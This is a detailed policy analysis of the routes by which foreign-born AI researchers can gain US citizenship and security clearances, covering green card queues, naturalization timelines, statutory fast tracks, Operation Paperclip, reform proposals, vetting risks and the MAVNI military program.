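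The Appeal Board made a similar decision about a young man who was born in the United States but grew up in Taiwan, where his parents live. A judge had granted him a clearance, partly because he was a native-born American. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 22-02603* (2026), the Board reversed the grant, citing his regular calls and visits to his parents, his few ties to the United States, and the military service Taiwan required him to perform in 2023. The Board wrote that his conduct and character were "not an issue in this case".

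Even family ties to a very unstable country can be acceptable if the family lives mainly in the United States. Hogan (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 23-02606*, granted a clearance to an American-born applicant whose parents were dual US-Libyan citizens and had recently spent eight months in Libya. Their principal home was in the United States, and he lived there with them.

These decisions show that foreign birth is neither necessary nor sufficient for a denial. But the assessment of leverage is less individual than the government's answer implies. In the China-born engineer's case, the judge did not need evidence that any Chinese official had approached the engineer's parents or even knew who they were. He relied mainly on the parents' closeness to their son and on the Chinese government's general conduct, which would be the same for any other applicant with parents in China.

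An applicant's family abroad may be able to move to the United States. US citizens can sponsor their parents for green cards without the annual limits that apply to many other relatives. For the researcher from Chengdu, bringing her parents to live in the United States could help her application more than references from colleagues. The Russia-born engineer's mother wanted to emigrate, but by 2026 her age, her health and US-Russian relations prevented it.

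## How long ordinary naturalization takes

A researcher born in Canada who joins an American lab in December 2026 could become a citizen, and so eligible for a clearance, in about 2033. The earliest realistic year is 2035 for a colleague born in China and 2036 for one born in India, and some would wait decades. Most of the difference comes from the queue for green cards, which depends on country of birth.

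### From a visa to a green card

Many researchers arrive on student visas. After a science degree they can usually work for up to three years without a new visa. Most then need a work visa such as an H-1B or O-1. An H-1B normally lasts six years at most, but an employer can keep extending it for someone waiting in a green card queue.

None of these visas leads directly to citizenship. The researcher first needs a green card, and getting one starts with a petition in one of several categories.

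| Category | Who qualifies | Who can file |
|---|---|---|
| EB-1, extraordinary ability | People at the top of their field | Employer or researcher |
| EB-1, outstanding professors and researchers | Internationally recognized researchers with three years' experience and a permanent research job | Employer |
| EB-2, national interest waiver | People with advanced degrees or exceptional ability whose work is important to the country | Employer or researcher |
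| EB-2, labor certification | People in jobs that need an advanced degree | Employer |

To get a labor certification, an employer must advertise the job and show the Labor Department that no qualified American is available, which often takes more than a year. Employers can skip most of this for jobs on a list of shortage occupations, but the Institute for Progress notes that the list includes only nurses and physical therapists.

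### Queues by country of birth

The law provides at least 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, according to Business Today's *US December 2025 visa bulletin* (2025). Many go to workers' spouses and children. EB-1 and EB-2 each get about 40,000, and people born in any one country can normally receive only 7 percent, or about 2,800 in each category. If applicants from other countries leave some unused, those who have waited longest can receive them.

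Demand from India and China far exceeds these limits, so applicants wait in order of their priority dates. A priority date is usually the day the government received the petition or, if the job requires labor certification, the application for that certification. The State Department's Visa Bulletin publishes cutoff dates each month, and only people with earlier priority dates can receive green cards.

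The table combines the November cutoffs from NoticeWatch's *Visa Bulletin priority dates* (2026) with two reports on December. Business Today's *US Visa Bulletin December 2026* (2026) reports that the dates for India did not change in December, and Garcia's *Visa Bulletin for December* (2026) reports the same for most other countries. The dates for China are from November.

| Country of birth | EB-1 cutoff | EB-2 cutoff |
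|---|---|---|
| Canada and most others | No queue | April 1, 2025 |
| China (mainland) | August 1, 2023 | October 1, 2021 |
| India | February 1, 2023 | November 1, 2013 |

An applicant's place in the green card queues depends on country of birth, not citizenship. A researcher born in Shanghai who became a Canadian citizen still waits in China's queue, although she would count as Canadian for a limited access authorization. Marriage can help, because applicants may use their spouse's country of birth instead.

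The cutoffs can also move backwards. India's EB-2 date moved back ten months in June 2026, from July 2014 to September 2013. The next month there were no EB-2 green cards for Indians, while most other countries had no EB-2 queue, according to UT Southwestern's *July 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026). By November, the EB-2 cutoff for Canadians was 19 months in the past.

Restrictions on immigration from certain countries have reduced the number of visas issued, so the State Department has moved cutoff dates forward to let other applicants use the year's supply. Grados (2026) reports in *Green Card en EEUU* that the department has warned it may have to move the dates back again if demand exceeds the annual limits.

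### Five years as a permanent resident

Most permanent residents can become citizens after five years. Spouses of citizens may need only three, and Congress has created a few other shortcuts. Time on a temporary visa does not count, so someone who spent six years on a doctorate and six more at a lab still has the full five years ahead of her when she gets her green card. She can apply up to 90 days before the five years end.

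During those five years she must spend at least 30 months physically in the United States and maintain continuous residence there. A trip of more than six months is presumed to break that continuity, and a trip of a year or more normally does. A lab that sends a permanent resident to its London office for a year could therefore delay her citizenship by several years.

Applicants also need to show good moral character, pass English and civics tests, and take the oath of allegiance. In the years before 2026, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides these cases, typically took around half a year to process a citizenship application.

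### What a lab can speed up

An employer has the most influence at the petition stage. It can hire good lawyers, collect evidence for an EB-1 petition instead of settling for EB-2, and file soon after the researcher starts. For about $3,000 it can buy premium processing, which commits USCIS to act on most petitions within 15 business days, or 45 for national interest waivers, though USCIS may respond by asking for more evidence. In October 2026, the White House was reviewing a proposal to change these deadlines, according to Prokerala's *Indian EB-2 green card queue stays frozen in 2013*.

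After that, money helps much less. The government offers no premium service for the green card application itself or for naturalization, and a lab cannot buy a better place in the queue. The lab can pay the citizenship application fee, which was $710 online under the 2024 fee schedule, but only the researcher can apply.

New hires may already have a place in the queue. A researcher whose previous employer's petition was approved normally keeps its priority date, although the new employer has to file again. An Indian engineer whose first employer petitioned for him in 2019 could be years ahead of an equally talented colleague who has just finished a doctorate.

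### Three researchers who start in December 2026

Suppose three researchers, born in Canada, China and India, join a lab in December 2026. None has an earlier priority date or a spouse who would change the result. The lab files an EB-1 petition for each on March 1, 2027, and USCIS approves all three.

The Canadian does not have to wait in a queue, so she can apply for her green card when the lab files its petition. In this example, the green card application is assumed to take a year and naturalization six months.

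For the other two, it assumes that the queues stay as long as they are now:

green card date = petition date + (bulletin date − cutoff date)

For China, the November 2026 bulletin had a cutoff of August 2023, a gap of three years and three months. Adding that to March 2027 gives June 2030. India's gap in December was three years and ten months, which gives January 2031. Neither estimate needs an extra year for processing, because USCIS currently lets people apply before their final cutoff arrives. The EB-1 filing cutoff for both countries was July 2024.

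| Step | Born in Canada | Born in China | Born in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at the lab | December 2026 | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| Lab files EB-1 petition | March 2027 | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| Green card | March 2028 | June 2030 | January 2031 |
| Applies for citizenship | December 2032 | March 2035 | October 2035 |
| Becomes a citizen | June 2033 | September 2035 | April 2036 |
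| **Earliest year for a clearance application** | **2033** | **2035** | **2036** |

If USCIS approved the Canadian's green card in six months, she could become a citizen in December 2032. Even then, she would have worked at the lab for six years before it could sponsor her for a clearance.

The estimates depend heavily on the assumption about queues. UT Southwestern's *December 2025 Visa Bulletin* (2025) lists the cutoffs from a year earlier, which show how fast each queue has moved since. China's EB-1 cutoff advanced by only about six months in the 11 months to November 2026, so that queue is getting longer. The next table compares the two assumptions and adds EB-2, with a national interest waiver petition filed on the same day.

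| Country of birth and category | Clearance application if the queue keeps its length | Clearance application if the cutoff keeps last year's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, EB-1 | 2033 | 2033 |
| Canada, EB-2 | 2034 | 2033 |
| China, EB-1 | 2035 | 2038 |
| China, EB-2 | 2037 | 2046 |
| India, EB-1 | 2036 | 2036 |
| India, EB-2 | 2045 | 2060 |

These dates show that the green card category matters more than anything else a lab controls. An Indian researcher who qualifies for EB-1 could become a citizen nine, or perhaps 24, years earlier than one who qualifies only for EB-2. The later dates are not forecasts, since Congress could change the limits and many people will leave the queues.

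### The OpenAI researcher refused a green card

A petition or application can also fail. In April 2025, USCIS refused a green card to Kai Chen, a Canadian researcher at OpenAI who had lived in the United States for 12 years. Colleagues said she was crucial to the company's GPT-4.5 model. Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, announced the refusal on X and warned that turning away such people risked America's lead in AI.

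Chen kept her job and planned to work remotely from Vancouver while she tried to resolve the problem. OpenAI said the application predated her time at the company and may have had paperwork problems. There seems to be no public account of how the case ended.

If OpenAI was right about the paperwork, the case is better evidence of how much depends on a filing that a new employer did not prepare than of hostility to foreign researchers, though people often cite it for the latter. None of Chen's 12 years counted toward the five she would need as a permanent resident.

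### The May 2026 memorandum

Most researchers already in the country get their green cards without leaving, through adjustment of status. The alternative is to apply for an immigrant visa at a US consulate abroad. Most employment-based green cards go through adjustment, according to Hunton's *USCIS Elevates Discretion in Adjustment of Status Adjudications*.

In a memorandum of May 21, 2026 (PM-602-0199), USCIS told officers to treat adjustment of status as "extraordinary" relief, even for people who meet every legal requirement. A law firm's article on Mondaq quotes the memo's statement that keeping lawful status on a visa such as the H-1B "is not sufficient, on its own" for approval. The agency's press statement went further. *USCIS Green Card Memo Creates Uncertainty* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that a spokesman said temporary visitors would have to apply from their home countries except in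 extraordinary circumstances.

The government softened this within days. The spokesman suggested to reporters that people who provided an economic benefit or served the national interest could stay. The Department of Homeland Security, USCIS's parent department, then said the policy would have "no noticeable impact" on skilled professionals who had followed the law, according to *Trump admin walks back green card memo as Asian backlogs loom* (Samson, 2026). On May 29, USCIS described the memo as a reminder of officers' existing discretion, according to *USCIS Policy Memorandum Impacting Adjustment of Status Applications* (Brooks, LaMorticella and colleagues). The agency did not withdraw the memo.

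USCIS argues that Congress meant temporary visitors to go home, and that moving applications to consulates would free its staff for other work. Its critics point out that Congress created adjustment of status in 1952 and has expanded it repeatedly. A 1990 law explicitly lets H-1B workers seek permanent residence without endangering their temporary status, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Green Card Policy Shuns Decades of Legal Immigration Norms* (2026). An older immigration decision, *Matter of Arai*, says that officers should ordinarily approve applications when there are no adverse factors.

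Researchers can still apply from inside the country, and officers can still approve their applications. One lawyer told Bloomberg Government it was "business as usual" for H-1B holders, though others expected closer checks on whether applicants had kept to the terms of their visas. USCIS soon began asking some applicants for more evidence, according to the law firm Fredrikson. These accounts come from the first weeks and don't show whether USCIS now refuses more researchers.

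A second policy took effect on August 5. *New USCIS Rule* (Pérez, 2026) reports that officers can now deny an application that lacks required evidence without first asking for it. A missing document that would once have delayed a researcher's application by a few months could now lead to its denial.

On October 5, immigrant families, workers, unions and other groups sued in Boston to overturn both policies. AILA, the immigration lawyers' association, helped bring the case. According to its *New Lawsuit Challenges Administration Policies Threatening Green Card Applicants with Family Separation*, the plaintiffs object that under the memo, applying from inside the country counts against applicants, who then need "unusual or even outstanding" circumstances to overcome it. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

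If USCIS did send researchers abroad, they would keep their place in the queue, so the timelines might change little. Their labs would lose their work for a time, and consulates could refuse their visas and leave them outside the country. People from the 75 countries for which the administration has stopped issuing immigrant visas might have no way to get a green card. The list announced in January 2026 included Russia and Iran but not Canada, China or India.

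### Pauses, fees and stricter screening

In November and December 2025, the administration froze all immigration applications from nationals of countries under its travel ban and announced that it would treat their nationality as a "significant negative factor", according to ARLnow's *USCIS adjudication freezes melted by federal judge* (2026). The freeze affected permanent residents who had completed their five years and were waiting for citizenship.

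The ban covered 39 countries by 2026, including Iran but not Canada, China or India. On June 5, a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled the indefinite hold unlawful (Law360, *Judge Slams Gov't For 'Pretextual' Immigration Filing Pause*), though an appeal could still overturn the ruling. The hold alone could add half a year to an Iranian researcher's wait without any finding about her personally.

The best-known new fee applies at an earlier stage. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new H-1B workers coming from abroad, and the government was still defending it in court in May 2026. Guidance from October 2025 exempts most people who switch from a student visa to an H-1B inside the country. The charge therefore makes it much more expensive to hire from a lab in Toronto than from a doctoral program in California.

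Naturalization has also become stricter. For applications filed since October 20, 2025, officers ask up to 20 civics questions instead of 10, and applicants need 12 correct answers instead of 6. Few AI researchers should have trouble with the test. Two policies from August 2025 give officers more discretion. Under one, officers look for positive evidence of good character, such as community involvement and paying taxes, as well as the absence of crimes. The other revives neighborhood investigations, in which officers may interview an applicant's neighbors and colleagues. A lab can help by providing letters from managers and coworkers when the researcher applies.

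## Laws and proposals that shorten the wait for citizenship

Two existing laws could together make a foreign researcher a citizen in about a year. The first lets the CIA director and two other officials grant someone permanent residence without a wait for a green card. The second waives most of the five years that permanent residents normally wait before they can become citizens. But Congress capped the first at 100 people a year and the second at five, so together they could help only a few of a frontier lab's staff. Most current proposals would speed up green cards without shortening the five-year wait. Military service can also lead to fast citizenship, under separate laws.

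### Section 316(f) and its limit of five people a year

In 1985, Congress added what is now section 316(f) of the Immigration and Nationality Act as part of an intelligence law. The provision, in the *Aliens and Nationality* title of the U.S. Code, applies to a person who "has made an extraordinary contribution" to US national security or intelligence activities. The director of central intelligence, the attorney general and the immigration commissioner must all agree that the person meets this test. The first and last posts no longer exist, but their successors now hold this power.

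An applicant who passes the test in section 316(f) needs only one year of continuous residence in the United States. The section also lifts the ban on naturalizing recent members of communist parties, which could matter to a researcher who joined the Chinese Communist Party as a student. A separate provision, reproduced by OpenJurist, can lift the same ban for past members who have made a contribution, even if it is not extraordinary. People who have persecuted others, committed serious crimes or endangered US security cannot use section 316(f).

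Section 316(f) does not waive the separate rule that only permanent residents can naturalize, so an applicant still needs a green card. However, the required year of residence can apparently come before the green card. When Congress created a similar shortcut in 1996 for the families of foreign agents who died because someone leaked their role, it required a year of residence "after being lawfully admitted for permanent residence", but Section 316(f) does not include that wording.

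The China-born researcher in the earlier timeline would get her green card in June 2030 and become a citizen in September 2035. Under section 316(f), she could apply for citizenship as soon as she had the green card and might be a citizen by the end of 2030, though she would still spend more than three years in the green card queue.

Nothing in the text excludes AI researchers or requires the contribution to be secret. A non-citizen who discovered how a foreign government was stealing model weights might qualify. But she must make her contribution before she becomes a citizen, and such contributions are easiest to make in classified work, most of which is closed to non-citizens.

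The cap of five places a year rules out wider use, since the hypothetical lab would need 80 years to cover its 400 non-citizens even if it received every place. The intelligence director must also notify four congressional committees before each application. The government does not seem to publish how many people have become citizens this way.

### The CIA's 100 green cards

The second law dates from 1949 and covers permanent residence, the step before citizenship. Under the U.S. Code, the CIA director, the attorney general and the immigration commissioner can admit a person for permanent residence if they find that doing so serves national security or is essential to intelligence work. This applies even if immigration law would otherwise keep the person out. The attorney general can delegate his part of the decision to senior officials in the Justice Department's Criminal Division.

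The limit of 100 people a year includes immediate family, so it would cover 25 households of four. As with section 316(f), there appear to be no public figures on how often the provision is used.

This test suits an AI researcher better than the one in section 316(f) because it depends on the country's interest in having her rather than on what she has already done. It would spare her the petition and the queue, but she would still need five years as a permanent resident unless she also qualified under section 316(f). Getting chosen would be difficult because the statute gives neither her nor her employer a way to apply, and the CIA has other uses for the places, such as protecting foreign agents and defectors.

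### Private bills and a law that lasted two days

Congress can also pass a private law, which applies only to the people it names. Private immigration laws usually grant a green card, often by taking one from the yearly allowance for the person's country of birth. In principle Congress could waive any step, including the five-year wait, but a private law still has to pass both chambers and go to the president. Congress has enacted very few in the past 20 years. One, in 2012, gave permanent residence to Victor Chukwueke, a Nigerian who had come to the United States as a teenager for surgery on facial tumors and had won a place at medical school.

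The House committee that handles these bills generally expects applicants to have tried every other option first. A researcher in the green card queue would have trouble meeting that condition, because she can get a green card by waiting. Someone like Kai Chen, the OpenAI researcher who was refused a green card in 2025, might have a better case.

The notes to section 316 contain a more useful precedent. On December 30, 2005, Congress cut the five-year wait to three years for certain people who needed citizenship to represent the United States at an international event. They had to have an approved petition for extraordinary ability, the EB-1 category that many AI researchers use. Immigration officials had 30 days to decide and could charge an extra $1,000. They could also refuse the faster decision on national security grounds, with no review.

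The law expired on January 1, 2006. Its best-known beneficiary was Tanith Belbin, a Canadian-born ice dancer who won an Olympic silver medal for the United States seven weeks later. A similar law for AI researchers could keep the same structure, with a classified contract in place of the sporting event.

| Shortcut | Step it removes | Limit | Could a lab researcher use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 316(f) | Most of the five years after a green card | 5 people a year | Only after an extraordinary contribution |
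| CIA authority | Petition and green card queue | 100 people a year, with families | Only if the three officials choose her |
| Private law | Usually the queue | None | Yes, but Congress rarely passes one |

### Operation Paperclip

Advocates of faster routes often cite Operation Paperclip, which brought more than 1,600 German and Austrian scientists, engineers and technicians to the United States between 1945 and 1959. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun arrived in September 1945 with the first few. They had no visas. The Army held them in custody, put them to work on short contracts and left their immigration status to be settled later.

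President Truman approved a larger program in September 1946, on condition that it exclude anyone who had been more than a nominal Nazi or had actively supported Nazism. The military agency that ran Paperclip saw this condition as an obstacle and had unfavorable reports rewritten. In 1947, American officials in Germany described von Braun, who had been an SS officer, as a potential security threat. A revised report in 1948 softened that judgment, and he stayed in the United States.

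The immigration paperwork was largely a formality. Members of von Braun's group crossed from Texas into Mexico, collected visas at the US consulate in Ciudad Juárez and came back as permanent residents. Von Braun became a permanent resident this way in late 1949 and a citizen in April 1955, more than five years later and almost ten years after he arrived in the United States.

Operation Paperclip gave Wernher von Braun, its best-known recruit, fast entry and early access to secret work, but not fast citizenship. By the time he took the oath of citizenship, his team had built and flown the Redstone, a missile designed to carry nuclear warheads. Under today's rules, as a noncitizen he would have needed a limited access authorization to do any classified work, and he could not have seen the Restricted Data on the warhead.

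The program also shows the risk of letting the office that wants a scientist control his file. Arthur Rudolph, another of the Germans, became a citizen in 1954 and later managed development of the Saturn V moon rocket. In 1984 he left the country and gave up his citizenship after the Justice Department investigated his part in the use of forced labor at a German rocket factory. Stricter screening could have examined the same wartime record in 1945.

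### Proposals from labs and think tanks

In April 2026 Katrina Mulligan, who holds a senior national security post at OpenAI, proposed an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for foreign AI workers, whom she described as a strategic asset (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*). Unlike most ideas in this debate, hers concerns citizenship itself. There does not appear to be a published plan specifying which step she would shorten, who would choose and vet the applicants, or whether they would owe the government any service.

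The Institute for Progress proposes a "Project Paperclip 2.0", in which the Defense Department would identify the world's best AI researchers, including people at Chinese labs, and work with companies to recruit them. It cites the original Paperclip and a post-Cold War law that offered visas to Soviet scientists so that hostile states could not hire them. It also wants the department to use more of the 100 temporary visas set aside for researchers on its cooperative projects, because it uses only about 30 percent of them. Another recommendation would recover more than 300,000 green cards left unused in past years, which could shorten the queues considerably. None of the institute's 11 recommendations would change the five-year rule.

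Burke (2024), in *National Security AI Entrepreneur Visa*, mainly proposes a visa for company founders from friendly countries, which would not help a lab's employees. But he adds a more ambitious idea, also modeled on Paperclip. Each year the secretaries of defense and commerce would list about 1,000 people (ten times the CIA's limit) who could do most for American security and prosperity, and offer them green cards. Recipients would have to pass a background check after accepting.

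The Trump administration's Gold Card offers faster approval of a green card to applicants who pay a $15,000 fee, go through vetting and then pay $1 million. Kraus (2025) points out in *Trump’s Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* that Indian and Chinese applicants might still wait years because of per-country limits. A lab that can pay its top researchers tens of millions of dollars could afford the card, but it might do very little for a China-born researcher who already qualifies for EB-1.

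| Proposal | Who would sponsor | Who would vet | Service owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulligan's pathway | No public detail | No public detail | No public detail |
| Project Paperclip 2.0 | Defense Department, with companies | Not specified | No fixed term |
| Burke's list of 1,000 | Secretaries of defense and commerce | Government background check | None |
| Gold Card | The applicant, by paying | Federal government | None |

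None of these proposals requires a period of classified work in return. That is a weakness if the aim is to staff classified projects, because a researcher could get a green card or citizenship and then join a company with no government contracts.

### Bills in Congress

The idea of giving the Defense Department a power like the CIA's is several years old. In a House speech that Vote Smart reproduces, a member offered an amendment to the annual defense bill that would have let the secretary of defense select ten leading scientists a year through a competition. In June 2020, Representatives Jim Langevin, a Democrat, and Elise Stefanik, a Republican, introduced a related bill to admit essential scientists and technical experts, according to Ripon Advance's *Stefanik proposes bipartisan national security workforce bill*. Neither proposal became law.

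A broader bill would give green cards more directly to foreign students who earn a master's degree or doctorate in science or engineering at an American university. According to NAFSA's *Keep STEM Talent Act*, the employer would sponsor the graduate, obtain a labor certification and pay more than the local median salary for the occupation. The bill also provides for vetting the students, and the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security would report on the vetting to Congress every year. Graduates would need a job or job offer in their field but would have no obligation to the government. They would still spend five years as permanent residents before becoming citizens.

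The current Congress has shown little interest in faster citizenship. The Congressional Research Service's *Immigration Legislation and Issues in the 119th Congress* lists measures including mandatory detention for some non-citizens, higher application fees and permission for certain foreign workers to enter Wake Island, a Pacific military base. *H.R. 3536* (2025), a pending bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security or the State Department grant "special immigrant" status to certain Russians. That status leads to a green card, so the bill would shorten only the wait for a green card, the first part of the wait for citizenship.

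LegiScan's *Legislative Research* records a House bill from June 2026, H.R. 9249, that would instead limit green card petitions for people who once worked for companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The list has included Tencent, which develops its own AI models. The Institute for Progress, by contrast, would send recruiters to some of the companies on the list.

Kraus reports that David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said nobody on the AI team would work on immigration. When someone asked science adviser Michael Kratsios in July 2025 how the administration would recruit the best AI researchers, he talked mostly about electricians and other workers who build data centers.

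### Faster citizenship and the clearance investigation

A new citizen can apply for a clearance but may not get one. The China-born engineer who lost his case in July 2026 had been a citizen for four years. If he had naturalized five years sooner, his parents would still have lived in China, and the judge would have had the same reason to refuse him.

Fast citizenship may leave adjudicators with less evidence. For example, two China-born researchers might both naturalize in 2028 under a new law. If one came to California for a doctorate in 2018, American records would cover all ten years of addresses on her clearance form. If a government program recruited the other from a Shanghai lab in 2027, nine of his ten years would be in China, and he would have had little time to build the deep ties to the United States that SEAD 4 counts in an applicant's favor. A fast track would therefore help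 long-time residents much more than the recruits a new Operation Paperclip would bring.

One remedy would be for Congress to require the investigation used for Top Secret clearances before a fast-track naturalization, and to offer early citizenship only to people whom adjudicators would clear. The government already carries out this investigation on non-citizens who apply for limited access authorizations. Applicants who failed would continue on the ordinary route to citizenship. The requirement would slow the fast track, since the four disputed clearance cases described earlier took between 19 and 35 months.

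The arrest of an OpenAI employee has made it politically harder to shorten the wait for citizenship. On October 13, 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national with a green card, for allegedly planting a recording device in the company's headquarters. Alfozan had studied at MIT, worked at Meta and lived in the United States for more than a decade. Goswami (2026), in *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*, notes that the FBI acted quickly and publicized the arrest, a sign of how much the government thinks is at stake.

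The accusation is unproven, and one case can't show how often foreign researchers spy. But Alfozan resembled the people a fast track would favor, with a long American record and a job at a leading lab. If the allegation is true, screening for those credentials would not have been enough to identify the risk.

Kraus accepts that a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal secrets for their government, but he argues that labs can reduce the risk by vetting staff and improving computer security. He adds that these researchers will work on AI somewhere, and that the United States gains if they do it in America. This is a good argument for admitting them and letting them do commercial research, but a weaker one for early citizenship, since they can do that research on a visa or a green card.

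A better argument for citizenship is that foreign-born scientists can probably serve in sensitive jobs in large numbers once they naturalize. The National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) cites a report that about half of defense industry workers with advanced degrees in science and engineering were born abroad, compared with 34 percent elsewhere. The figures do not separate citizens from non-citizens, but many of these workers have probably naturalized, because so much defense work requires citizenship.

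### Dual nationality and mistakes in vetting

Some researchers may not want faster citizenship, because naturalizing would cost them their Chinese or Indian nationality. An Indian-born American can get a lifelong visa to visit and work in India, but China has no close equivalent. A new American with elderly parents in Chengdu would need the Chinese government's permission to visit them. A publicized program for "strategic" researchers could also draw attention to those parents. Section 316(f) partly addresses this problem by requiring officials to protect intelligence sources and methods during naturalization.

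The loss of Chinese nationality helps the US government because it ends the legal duties that China places on its citizens. It is mainly a difficulty for the researcher, who can decide whether to accept it if the program is voluntary.

Citizenship is also hard to take back. The government can deport permanent residents who commit certain crimes, but it can revoke citizenship only with clear and convincing evidence that the person was ineligible or lied to get it. Someone who was honest when taking the oath and became a spy five years later would go to prison but generally remain a citizen.

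However, seeing classified files requires a clearance, which an agency can suspend as soon as it has doubts. A vetting mistake could therefore make the wrong person a citizen, but it would not force the government to keep showing her classified files. The more serious danger is that the people who need the researchers will also influence the screening, as happened in Paperclip. Congress could reduce this danger by letting an agency with a classified project nominate researchers and having officials with no stake in the project investigate them.

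### Fairness to other immigrants and American workers

Whether a fast track leaves fewer green cards for other immigrants depends on which wait it shortens. A law that shortened only the usual five-year wait between a green card and citizenship would not, though a cancer researcher with the same qualifications might reasonably ask why she has to wait longer.

Moving AI researchers up the green card queue would make other applicants wait longer. In the hypothetical lab, 60 Indians are on temporary visas. If each brought one family member, they would need 120 green cards, or about 4 percent of the 2,800 EB-1 green cards that people born in India can normally count on each year. Several labs of that size would use a noticeable share. Congress could prevent the added delay by exempting the researchers' and their families' cards from the annual limits, but this would raise the total number of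 green cards issued.

American workers have a different complaint, which is that employers pass them over for foreign visa holders. In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it had done this (Sinkewicz 2026, *OpenAI to pay $3.2 million to settle DOJ allegations*). The company allegedly kept jobs connected with green card applications off its careers website and required paper applications for them. If labs could also nominate their staff for citizenship, critics would expect them to use the privilege for ordinary recruitment.

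Kraus replies that the effect on American jobs is hard to predict, because foreign researchers also start companies and restrictions may push firms to hire abroad. He cites a 2024 Pew poll in which 71 percent of Trump supporters and 87 percent of Harris supporters favored admitting more highly skilled immigrants. Pew did not ask about letting some of them become citizens ahead of others, and it conducted the poll two years before the OpenAI arrest.

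## The MAVNI program of citizenship through military service

The Military Accessions Vital to the National Interest (MAVNI) program is the closest modern test of offering citizenship in exchange for scarce skills. Between 2008 and 2016, the US military used the program to enlist about 10,400 non-citizens who had medical training or spoke languages the military needed. In return for several years of service, they could become citizens within months, without a green card.

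Exchanging military service for citizenship worked while the government naturalized recruits before it had finished investigating them. Once the Pentagon insisted on finishing the investigations first, thousands of recruits had to wait, more than a thousand lost their legal status, and the military stopped taking new recruits through the program.

### The two laws behind the program

The armed forces can normally enlist only citizens, other US nationals (mainly people born in American Samoa), permanent residents and people from three Pacific island states. Section 504 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code makes an exception for anyone else whose enlistment is "vital to the national interest". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Nationals in the U.S. Armed Forces* (2024), MAVNI was the first use of this exception.

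MAVNI recruits can become citizens under Section 329 of the Immigration and Nationality Act, which applies only during periods of hostilities that Congress or the president has designated. People who serve honorably in such a period can apply at once, without the usual five years of residence, and do not need a green card if they were in the United States when they enlisted. They must still show a year of good character, pass the English and civics tests, and take the oath of allegiance.

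President Bush designated the current period of hostilities in 2002, starting from September 11, 2001, and it was still in force in August 2024. If a president ended it, new recruits would have to use the peacetime law, section 328, which requires a year of service and a green card, so a recruit on a student visa would have no military route to citizenship.

Under both sections, the government can revoke the citizenship of anyone who leaves the military under other than honorable conditions before completing five years of honorable service. Civilians who naturalize in the ordinary way face no such condition.

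### Who could enlist

MAVNI accepted refugees, people with asylum or temporary protected status, and holders of many kinds of temporary visa, including the student, H-1B and O-1 visas common at AI labs. From 2014 it also accepted some people whom the government had protected from deportation because they came to the country as children. Applicants needed two years in a qualifying status, with no trip abroad longer than 90 days. Permanent residents did not need the program because they could already enlist.

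Medical recruits had to fill a specialty in which the military had a shortage. The others had to speak a listed language and know its culture. They committed to at least three years on active duty or six in the reserves. Earlier lists included Chinese. The last list, in a September 2016 memorandum reproduced by the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2017), included Hindi and Arabic but not Chinese, Russian or Persian.

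The recruits were unusually well educated. Margaret Stock, the immigration lawyer and Army reservist who proposed the program, recalled that most had bachelor's or master's degrees (Washington Examiner's *Military hopes to solve recruitment nightmare by appealing to legal immigrants*). In the pilot's first year, they averaged about 17 points higher than other Army recruits on the entrance test, which has a maximum score of 99.

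There seems to be no good public figure for how many MAVNI recruits left the military early. A 2011 study by CNA, a military research organization, found that non-citizen recruits were less likely than citizens to leave early, but most of those non-citizens were permanent residents who had enlisted in the ordinary way.

### From enlistment to the oath

In the program's good years, a recruit went through these steps:

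1. He signed an enlistment contract and waited for a place in basic training. Reservists could start attending drills in the meantime.
2. An officer certified on a form, the N-426, that he was serving honorably. The military often did this after a single day of qualifying service, according to Midpage's *Kirwa v. United States Department of Defense* (2018).
3. He sent the certificate to USCIS with a citizenship application, for which service members pay no fee.
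4. USCIS ran its own background checks, interviewed him and gave him the two tests.
5. He took the oath, often at the end of basic training, because from 2009 USCIS handled the whole process on some military bases.

From 2010 to 2017, USCIS typically took about three months to decide a military citizenship application. An Indian engineer with a master's degree could therefore become a citizen in the year he enlisted, while a colleague who joined a company and qualified only for an EB-2 green card might wait decades. The program was also open to Chinese citizens, who have almost no chance of a limited access authorization. They filed 5,223 military applications of all kinds between 2010 and 2021, the fourth-highest total of any nationality in GAO's *Military Naturalizations* (2022).

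From 2010, the Pentagon's policy was to keep new MAVNI recruits out of jobs that required a clearance at enlistment. The Pentagon also did not intend to consider them for clearances, even as citizens, until they had lived in the United States long enough for a thorough investigation.

### Growth and early warnings

James Clapper, then the Pentagon's intelligence chief, gave the first serious warning in February 2010. He wrote that recruits were serving on active duty without security screening, which he called "an unacceptable vulnerability". The pilot had expired two months earlier, and the Pentagon did not reopen it until May 2012, when new screening rules were ready. Every recruit was then supposed to undergo the investigation, now called Tier 5, that is used for Top Secret clearances.

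The Pentagon then raised its recruitment goals much faster than the services could screen people.

| Period | Recruitment goal or limit |
|---|---|
| November 2008 to December 2009 | 1,000 |
| January 2010 to May 2012 | On hold |
| From May 2012 | 1,500 a year |
| Fiscal year 2015 | 3,200 |
| Fiscal year 2016 | 5,200 |
| Fiscal year 2017 | 1,400 |

The target for fiscal year 2016 was 5,200 recruits, 5,000 of them for the Army. There appears to be no public count of actual recruits for each year. Some recruits ended up in jobs that had little to do with their skills. Sources told Fox News in 2017 that the program had drifted into hiring cooks, drivers and mechanics. If so, the military was using its most demanding investigation on people whose jobs did not require scarce skills.

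The inspector general's June 2017 report, most of which is redacted, lists recruits who had close and continuous contact with foreign intelligence services, had roommates linked to terrorist organizations, or were willing to support their home country in a crisis. Others had declined to become citizens. The public version does not give the number of recruits in each group, so it is unclear how common these problems were.

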